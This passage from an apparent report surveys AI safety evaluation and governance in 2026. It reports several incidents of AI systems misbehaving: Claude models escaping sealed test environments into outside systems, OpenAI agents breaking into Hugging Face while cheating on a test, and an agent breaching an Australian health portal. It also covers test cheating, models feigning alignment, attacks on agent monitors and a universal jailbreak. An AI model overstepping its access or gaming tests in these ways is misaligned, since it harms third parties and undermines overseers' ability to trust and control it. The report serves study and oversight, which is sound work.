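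The dataset is more informative about who works on models. The compilers searched the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026 for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Only 150 papers (16%) were affiliated with or funded by one of these, compared with five of the nine papers from 2019. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of all affiliations, which would raise the 2026 share to only 17 or 18%. So most people who publish safety research at these conferences seem to work outside the organisations in the headcount, much as the headcount's critic from CHAI had argued. The compilers did not try to score how much any of the papers reduces serious risks.

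The ranking of organisations depends on the rules for giving credit. In the compilers' ranking, the training programme MATS leads with 48 papers, followed by the AI institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. But the compilers credited training programmes even when the authors had only thanked them, and they were more lenient towards non-profits than towards companies. If one affiliated author is enough for an organisation to get credit, companies dominate, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

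### Access and independence

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) divides the work by sector: governments set the boundaries, businesses build safety into their products, and academia supplies methods and evidence. In practice the roles overlap, and non-profits do much of the outside testing. What each group can contribute depends largely on how much it can see and whether it can publish its findings.

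Frontier developers have the most access to their models, including every checkpoint, the training data and records of how their own staff use them, so they can look for problems long before release. But they are also judging their own products, and access doesn't guarantee that they will find the problems. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules, to test whether the model will break them.

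Independent non-profits have less reason to be lenient, but they depend on developers for access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which make measurements less noisy. White-box access covers all the internals and allows retraining. Outsiders usually get black-box access and often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short tests with limited access make evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

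Developers have also controlled what evaluators could publish. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR's reviews can still have an effect. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version in response. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

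The case for deeper access grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the company's procedures can matter as much as the model. Apollo proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company, with the same access as employees. Apollo was arguing for work it hoped to do itself, but the incident does illustrate the gap in the usual tests.

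Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators in that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it cannot veto METR's findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms:

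| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls | Six staff for four months; may explain its limits publicly |
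| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | On site for six weeks |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Two separate assessments |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; also publishes |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards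 exist yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. A narrow scope can be enough to answer a narrow question if the public knows what the evaluator couldn't see, so Apollo's right to explain its limits matters a great deal.

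Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. But it also chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that several evaluators have signed an open letter against such commercial ties. Accenture is too big to depend on one client's fees, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with a business partner.

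Government institutes have more secure resources than most non-profits. The UK's AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year in funding, priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and over 100 technical staff, at least twice the 50 listed in the technical table of the 2025 headcount. It doesn't need developers' money, but it still relies on collaboration with them for access to models before release. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that a government institute may get no more time than a small non-profit.

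Access is also unequal among governments. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied the joint tests run by an international network of these institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. In all three published exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators are independent only if they can run and repeat tests, sustain the work over time and publish freely. They also examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that those that designed their own tests but did not control the necessary infrastructure were at most partly independent.

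University researchers can usually choose their own questions and publish critical results, and open-weight models give them full access to the internals. But they rarely see a frontier model before release, and a provider can withdraw the credits that pay for their experiments. So they are better placed to invent and test methods on small models than to certify what a frontier developer has built. Developers can then adopt those methods, as Anthropic's agents did with a method for editing refusals.

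### The automated alignment researchers

Computing power may now replace some research staff. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, published a study of AI agents that do alignment research. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and leaking private information. The models the agents tried to improve were small, mostly with 2 to 7 billion weights.

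Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could read the result before trying again.

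For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on some tests and neglecting another.

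The best methods improved results on all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but other abilities may have suffered unnoticed.

They then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting an agent from a human idea made no clear difference to the result.

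Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20% on average. These figures compare the average human idea with the best of roughly 150 scored automated methods. Anthropic's summary also compares the best of each, where the agents' lead was only about 20%. The humans had one try and no chance to learn from the results. If 150 equally good methods differed only by normally distributed measurement noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. For these reasons, Anthropic says it does not regard the result as a direct comparison. It sees evidence for a workflow in which AI finds promising methods and people refine them.

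An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of the processors used for training and of the people who built the tests and the agents' working environment.

The trial on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint is more relevant to frontier developers, but its evidence is weaker. The agent in this trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, used the simulated audit to choose its training examples, and the 65% is a score on the same kind of audit. In the experiments on small models, that audit was an independent check. No one tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably"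 and adds "well-characterized", which describes the findings better.

### Which human work stays scarce

If these results hold up, the supply of people who can improve a model's score on an existing test will matter less, and building good tests will matter more, because agents have no target when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have measured it. Original research also remains valuable, because the agents were mostly refining ideas that people had already had. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one technique from the published literature, and removing the literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21% in a single trial.

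People also have to decide what a body of results shows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK institute (2026), focuses on tasks with no clear measure of success, where human judgement is itself unreliable. One example is deciding how far a test on today's model predicts the behaviour of a much stronger one. Another is combining evidence that shares the same weaknesses. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a deceptive model. If their errors are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases, but if they share a blind spot, it could be once in ten. Someone who wrongly assumes the errors are independent will be far too confident, even though every individual result is correct.

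Automation could make this problem worse. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating, so one blind spot could affect all three stages. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval favours the errors people fail to notice. Human teams share assumptions too, and agents may eventually get better at such judgements. Until someone shows that they have, the field needs experienced people to choose the questions and challenge the conclusions. Independent evaluators are also scarce because they need permission to enter a company and the standing to contradict it in public. Cheap agents can run more tests, but they can't provide either.

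### What model research cannot do alone

An evaluator who sends questions to a model over the internet cannot prove from the answers which weights produced them. Even a perfect evaluation cannot show whether the company later runs the same model in its data centres, or runs a more dangerous one internally. Embedded staff can inspect records and ask questions, but the developer's own systems produce those records. Verifying what runs on the chips requires the hardware checks described earlier.

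A research organisation also cannot make a developer cooperate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access "remains dependent on developer discretion". METR's risk report covered only the four companies that took part, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose which evaluators to let in. Both have signed a White House accord that commits them to outside auditors, but the commitment is voluntary. A developer that declines to be tested risks little more than bad publicity unless a law or contract requires the testing.

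## How governance work connects hardware checks and model tests

Governance work includes writing the laws or contracts needed to oblige developers to accept testing. Its products are mostly documents, and nearly all of them depend on measurements or devices that other people supply.

### What governance organisations produce

Governance researchers study which rules would work and what they would cost. Lawyers turn a proposal into definitions, duties and penalties, and standards writers specify how a company can show that it complies. Treaty designers look for deals that states can accept without trusting each other. Advisers brief ministers on the options, while campaigners press legislators to act.

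A rule can require almost nothing if it leaves out the technical details. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means. A developer could allow a few days of black-box queries and call that appropriate. Their scale, from black-box to white-box access, would let drafters specify how much access is required. Producing it took people who know what an evaluator can learn from a model's internals, and the team included researchers at both MIT's computer science laboratory and GovAI.

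Treaty design depends just as much on engineers. Aarne and Petrie describe the international body that an agreement based on FlexHEGs would eventually need. It would have to approve a common design, oversee production, and decide which chips are powerful enough to regulate. They think it could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. Diplomats can negotiate the body's membership, but they need a hardware specialist to estimate how many of these cards could replace a banned cluster.

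Some technical organisations also write directly for policymakers. METR's publications list, *Updates*, includes responses to five US government consultations between 2023 and 2025, the first under its old name, ARC Evals. One consultation was about a proposed requirement to report large training runs and computing clusters. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face break-in.

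### A training cap, from drafting to enforcement

Suppose two rival states agree that no developer may use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a model, and that any model above a certain capability level must pass safety tests before release. No such agreement exists, and the 10^27 figure is only illustrative.

Governance researchers, perhaps at GovAI, IAPS or Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, would start by defining the rule. If an accelerator performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them reach the cap of 10^27 operations in about 116 days. But a developer could stop at 6 × 10^26 and start a "new" run of the same size from the saved weights. Each run would be legal, although training the final model would have taken 1.2 × 10^27 operations. The rule therefore has to count all the computing used to produce a model's weights. That includes computing the model uses to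 generate its own training examples, which can look much like the computing used to answer customers.

People who train models know these loopholes, and a drafter who doesn't consult them will probably miss some. States also need their advice after the agreement starts. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years the same cap would allow a model that would have exceeded it eightfold at the start. Aarne and Petrie recommend that states monitor their technical thresholds and renegotiate them.

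Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute would set the capability threshold for the tests. Both states have to be able to apply it and get the same answer, which is difficult because the result can depend on how they count cheating. Suppose the threshold is success in half of all attempts at a set of difficult tasks. A model makes 100 attempts, completes the task as intended in 45 and gets a passing score in another 10 by exploiting a flaw in the test. It scores 45%, below the threshold, if those 10 count as failures, 55% if they count as successes, and exactly 50% if they are left out.

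Without a shared test, each state could score its own models leniently and still claim to comply. An agreement would therefore need to fix the scoring rules, the time and computing power allowed for each attempt, and who settles disputes. METR faced a problem of this kind when it scored GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks would have to stay secret, because developers could train on them, so both sides would have to trust whoever kept them.

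Hardware researchers would supply the evidence for the cap. RAND and Oxford's hardware lab work on the overall system, while companies such as Amodo and TamperSec work on the parts. How precise the evidence must be depends on how much computing power a state has. A state with 500,000 registered accelerators of the kind described above can perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations in a year. One run at the cap uses 6.3% of that, so a verifier who could account for 90% of the state's capacity might miss a run more than one and a half times the legal size. Without good hardware evidence, states have to trust each other to obey the cap, and a state that expects its rival to cheat has a reason to cheat first.

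Someone then has to confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed. An evaluator can record a hash of the weights, and equipment in the data centre can check that the running model matches it. But the behaviour that users see also depends on the filters around the model, its standing instructions and the limits on different accounts. The hash would still match if a developer switched off a filter, yet even a trivial update to the weights would change it. Evaluators would have to identify which changes could affect a test result, hardware engineers would have to find a way to detect them, and lawyers would have to specify which ones require a new test.

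This gap already exists in voluntary testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreak and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration. The gap is older than GPT-5.5. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement that ARC would need to experiment on the final version of GPT-4 before anyone could reliably judge its risks.

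The last job is to respond to a breach, and only states can do it. Their decision would rest on technical evidence that is rarely conclusive. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of cheating in any given year. The checks raise a serious alarm in 90% of the years when it cheats and in 5% of the years when it is honest. After an alarm, the probability that it has cheated is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two-thirds. Few governments would want to impose sanctions when there was a one-in-three chance that the other side was innocent, so they would first need engineers and evaluators to investigate.

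The size of the breach matters too. Exceeding the cap by 2% because of a miscount is a different problem from secretly carrying out a run ten times over the limit. Aarne and Petrie present a simple model in which agreements can be stable under reasonable assumptions, but they acknowledge that it treats actions and outcomes as all or nothing. Negotiators would have to agree on a range of responses, such as a request for an explanation, an inspection, or a halt to chip deliveries. Without agreed responses, a party caught cheating would lose little, so even perfect detection would do little to deter cheating.

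### Deciding whether computing power served safety

Some proposals would reserve a share of a developer's computing power for safety research instead of capping training. The division of labour is even clearer here, because chips can show how much computing a job used but not whether the job made AI safer.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models such a policy. A developer divides its computing power among research that makes models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. In the starting allocation these get 50%, 5% and 45%. More capable models are more dangerous, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. At any moment the risk is

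hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace of progress] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is the model's capability and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The *h* term is the danger of spending time with a model of that capability, and the *k* term is the danger of training a stronger one. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control over AI) is 1 − e^(−*H*).

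Gan takes the probability at full speed, 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the results as a conditional scenario. If customers give up enough computing power to raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8% throughout, the probability falls to about 58%. Using more of the safety share early, when it protects against most of the later danger, lowers it to about 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, using more of the share early lowers it to 14%.

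The extra computing power could also come from capability research. That slows progress and gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays whatever customers would gain from the finished system. Which source is better depends partly on how much of the developer's computing already goes to research. When that share is above 64%, each percentage point taken from research causes less delay, and research is the better source in the model. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, while an estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is about half. These figures measure spending rather than computing power, and they combine research with free users and internal use. Reliable records from the chips could therefore improve the policy as well as help to enforce it.

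In the model, the regulator can see how computing power is used and enforce the allocation. Gan acknowledges that telling safety research from capability research is harder in practice than measuring computing power. A developer that spends 5% of its computing power on safety but needs to report 15% could relabel capability projects to make up the difference, and safety knowledge would grow no faster than before. Anthropic has reported that it used about 6% of its research computing for safety in one week of 2026, but an outsider would have to examine the projects to know what that figure includes.

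Even honest labels for safety research can be misleading, because some of that research also makes models more capable. For example, training a model to notice its own mistakes could make it both more truthful and better at research. Gan tested how much this matters using a regulator who must choose a fixed allocation before knowing how safety research works. In the main case, the regulator's choice could leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would. Knowing whether safety work also advances capability reduced that figure to zero, while knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive didn't reduce it.

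The exercise assumes that someone can answer the question perfectly and free of charge, so it exaggerates what a real reviewer could achieve, but it does show what the reviewer should look for. Model researchers could examine a sample of safety projects and judge what each one contributes to capability. Hardware records could then confirm that those projects ran and were as large as the developer claimed. Older pledges included neither check. OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, but such a promise means little to outsiders who can't see or judge the computing jobs.

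### What the events of 2026 require

Most of the commitments governments and companies made in 2026 require people who can assess models, but none yet clearly requires new verification hardware.

| Development | Model evaluators | Hardware verification | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Needed | Not needed | Under way, voluntary |
| White House accord | Needed if companies choose technical auditors | Not needed | Signed, voluntary |
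| Illinois audit law | Depends on what auditors must check | Probably not needed | State law |
| US–China incident channel | Needed to assess incidents | Not needed at first | Agreed, alert thresholds not public |
| US–China "joint guardrails" | Probably needed | Needed if they limit training | Announced without details |

The commitments to embedded evaluators have had the most visible effect. By October 2026 METR had staff working inside Anthropic. A few years earlier, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had taken part in informal trials with developers but had no formal arrangements for access. In November 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* still described outside assessment mainly as a way to confirm or add to evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

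Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four things Anthropic expects of an evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. This requirement rules out most ordinary auditors. The bank comparison is incomplete, because a bank can't choose its regulator, whereas Anthropic selected METR and could in principle end the arrangement.

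Much of this demand falls on the same few people, as METR's other work shows. In October and November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. In the six months to August, before the companies promised to embed evaluators, METR raised commitments of around $71 million, at least five times the combined amount offered by the two dedicated funding calls for hardware mechanisms.

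Funding is still a problem for the wider group of evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC article, quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks who will pay for the work and argues that it needs a viable business model. Tom's Guide reports that the non-profits in Anthropic's planned pilots would use their own funds. Using their own funds protects their independence but limits the work to groups that donors already support.

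Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them, and a contract that grants access to a building won't ensure that. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, but one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

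The White House accord of September widened the demand beyond two companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord encourages each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Under that wording, a company could hire METR to investigate its models, or an accounting firm to confirm that managers had followed their own procedures. The commitment concerns outside reviewers and doesn't ask Nvidia, which makes chips, to build anything.

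Illinois has gone further with SB 315, an audit law that imposes a legal duty and so doesn't rely on a company's goodwill. How much the law adds to the demand for evaluators will depend on what auditors have to examine. An auditor can check whether a company followed its published safety plan by reading records and interviewing staff, but checking whether the plan's claims about a model are true requires people who can test the model. Hardware verification would matter only if an auditor had to confirm computing use without relying on the company's records.

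The talks between the United States and China could eventually require both hardware checks and model tests. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments first discussed AI as part of trade negotiations in September. Days later they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the subject, which the White House calls "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council calls AI in the statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

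An incident channel needs a rule about what to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in the United States or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A breach of an Australian government health portal, which Australia attributed to an OpenAI agent, would not meet Triolo's test because it happened in neither country.

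Triolo also said that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. The staff would need to be able to read an agent's records to work out quickly whether it had acted on its own or a person had directed it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

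US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the dialogue a second technical purpose on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Evaluators at each country's institutes would do this work. The exchange could be a first step towards the shared test that a training agreement would need, although exchanging methods is much easier than accepting each other's results.

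On 20 November, after meeting President Xi in China, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change of position, as he had previously insisted that regulation would help China catch up. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. A joint promise to test models would mainly need evaluators. A limit on training would also need hardware verification, and most of the equipment for that exists only as prototypes and simulations.

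One part of the hardware work, location verification, has a more immediate use in enforcing export policy. At the same briefing, Trump said he wanted China to be able to buy only older American chips. To enforce that rule, officials need to know where the newer chips are.

### Technical staff close to policy

Many of these jobs don't clearly belong to any one organisation. A lawyer can't tell whether a hash mismatch is suspicious, and few engineers know what evidence a foreign ministry would need before accusing another state. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, writes that all of AI safety is short of staff, but that "technical work adjacent to policy is even more understaffed", particularly among senior researchers. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute in April that year.

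He says he moved mainly because progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and be able to coordinate on decisions, including ones that allow more time. His other main reason was that he thought he could have more influence at the institute than in a company's safety team, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed. His work there included safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and advice on diplomacy. He joined the British delegation to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

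Irving was recruiting when he made the claim, and he gave no headcount to support it. The institute now has a large technical staff, so its own shortage may have eased. But demand has also grown, and an incident channel between Washington and Beijing would create new posts in both governments. Irving applied his argument only to the next person choosing a job, and wrote that it would be bad if all technical safety researchers worked close to policy.

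One argument for separate specialist organisations is that policy staff would have to advise on secure hardware, which takes years of laboratory work to develop. Aarne and Petrie warn that chip companies in a hurry tend to compromise on security testing, and that the science of physical defences is less developed than cryptography. They see more promise in non-profit open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which develops designs for security chips. A few engineers in a ministry could commission or review such a project, but they couldn't replace it. A rival state may also accept an independent group more readily than one that answers to the other side's government.

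More technical staff in government wouldn't solve every problem. The UK institute had the experts it needed to find the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but it didn't get the opportunity to test the final configuration. In a case like that, a legal right of access would help more than another ten researchers. Separate organisations can also criticise each other, whereas an institute that helps write a threshold has some reason to defend it when a test goes wrong.

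Irving's advice therefore applies more strongly to some specialists than to others. Interpretability is one of the larger specialisms, so a few of its researchers could move into government without much harm to the work. Hardware verification is so small that losing one senior engineer might stop a prototype. A government that needs hardware advice might do better to pay that engineer for a few days a month.

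## Field-building: which organisations the training programmes supply

Few people can build hardware checks, and their number won't grow unless somebody trains or recruits more. The best-known training programmes mostly prepare people to study AI models. Some prepare people for policy work, but hardly any teach the engineering needed for hardware verification.

### From a first course to a job

A physics graduate who wants to work on AI safety might begin with one of BlueDot's free online courses or at a university group that Kairos supports. She could then attend a bootcamp. ML4Good (2026), for example, runs nine-day camps for about 20 people and looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course.

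The next stage is a supervised project. Kairos runs SPAR, which matches people with mentors for three months of part-time, remote research. People who need more technical training first can take ARENA's five-week course in London on neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations.

The next step is a full-time fellowship. At MATS she would spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, and could then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. GovAI offers a three-month fellowship in policy research, with cohorts in Washington and London. A record 74 people took part in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*. She might then find a job, or start an organisation with help from an incubator such as Catalyze or Halcyon.

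Few people follow exactly this route. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer 2026 course had come from AI safety work or fellowships.

The first stage has grown fastest. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026. Kairos (2026) reports that applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many applicants mentioned recent events such as the Hugging Face break-in. Kairos thinks that much of the increase came from weaker applicants, but that the number of strong ones rose too.

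| Programme | Latest intake | Reported outcome | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Over 10,000 trained in total | Names of some employers, no placement rate | Own records |
| SPAR, run by Kairos | 6,000 applicants, over 500 places expected | About 80 people in full-time AI safety jobs, across all Kairos programmes | AI search, then a check by staff |
| ARENA | 571 applicants, 26 finished | Six with full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months | Survey of all 26 on the last day |
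| MATS | About 2,200 applicants, about 120 offers | 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security | MATS's own alumni figures |

### What the placement figures can show

These outcomes are the programmes' own claims, and none of them shows how many people would have entered the field anyway. The problem is clearest at ARENA, where all six people with jobs had secured them before the course began. Six others were applying for jobs, and ARENA credits the course or its venue with starting two of those applications. Participants also rated their own skills much higher at the end, with their average score for evaluations rising from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, but nobody tested them independently.

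Kairos used an AI agent to find out where past SPAR participants now worked, and its staff checked each result. It counted only people in full-time jobs at organisations it considers committed to AI safety, so its count of 80 may be an underestimate. Kairos thinks SPAR was the main reason many of them entered the field, partly because some had taken part in no other programme. That is weak evidence, since a motivated person who missed SPAR could have applied somewhere else.

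One MATS announcement applies the 80% figure to its alumni in general, while another limits it to those who finished before 2025. The second excludes the newest graduates, who have had the least time to find work.

An older survey shows how much non-response can matter. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covered the first four cohorts and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of respondents, 78% were doing alignment or control research. The share among all alumni in those cohorts could have been anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such research, to 90%, if all of them were. People with good news are more likely to answer, so the true share was probably below 78%.

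Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is an outside evaluation of another programme based on research projects. It isn't fully independent, because the camp's organisers commissioned it and two directors of the evaluators' firm had taken part in the camp. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, Holton and Yagudin estimated from surveys that 5 to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. This implies that the camp spent only about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant.

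MATS spends far more on each person. A fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. If three in four fellows became researchers because of MATS, the stipend and computing alone would cost $36,000 per additional researcher. If only one in four did, the cost would be $108,000. Nobody has measured that share, which matters more to the programme's value than whether 70% or 80% of alumni stay in the field.

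The courses may help people mainly by getting them to finish. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time course that uses ARENA's materials and meets on Saturdays. On average, its participants put their chance of completing the material alone at 42%. One ARENA participant valued the structure and motivation more than the speed of learning.

### How the bottleneck moves

More trained people will produce more research only if there are experienced people to supervise them and money to pay them. As an invented example, suppose a field has 50 mentors who each train four people a year, and half of those trainees are ready for a job. That gives the field 100 candidates a year. If it has 40 research managers who can each take on two new employees a year, and enough money for 120 new salaries, it can add only 80 researchers, because its managers can't take on more.

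| Change | Trainees ready for a job | Places under managers | Salaries available | New researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| Twice as many applicants | 100 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| Twice as many mentors | 200 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| 15 more managers | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Twice as many mentors and 30 more managers | 200 | 140 | 120 | 120 |

At first the field is short of managers, so more applicants or more training would not raise the number of hires above 80. A larger pool of applicants might still make those hires more capable, because programmes could choose better people. With 15 more managers, the field runs short of trainees. If managers and trainees both increase enough, it runs short of money.

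Mentors and managers are often the same people, which makes the problem worse. If one manager switches to training, the field gains two job-ready trainees but loses places for two employees, so the number of new researchers falls from 80 to 78.

The published evidence broadly fits the first row. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors, even where organisations had money to hire. Technical organisations therefore tended to choose people who needed little supervision. A few larger ones had spare supervisors but no approval for extra posts. MATS calls the results impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it spoke to fewer people in governance.

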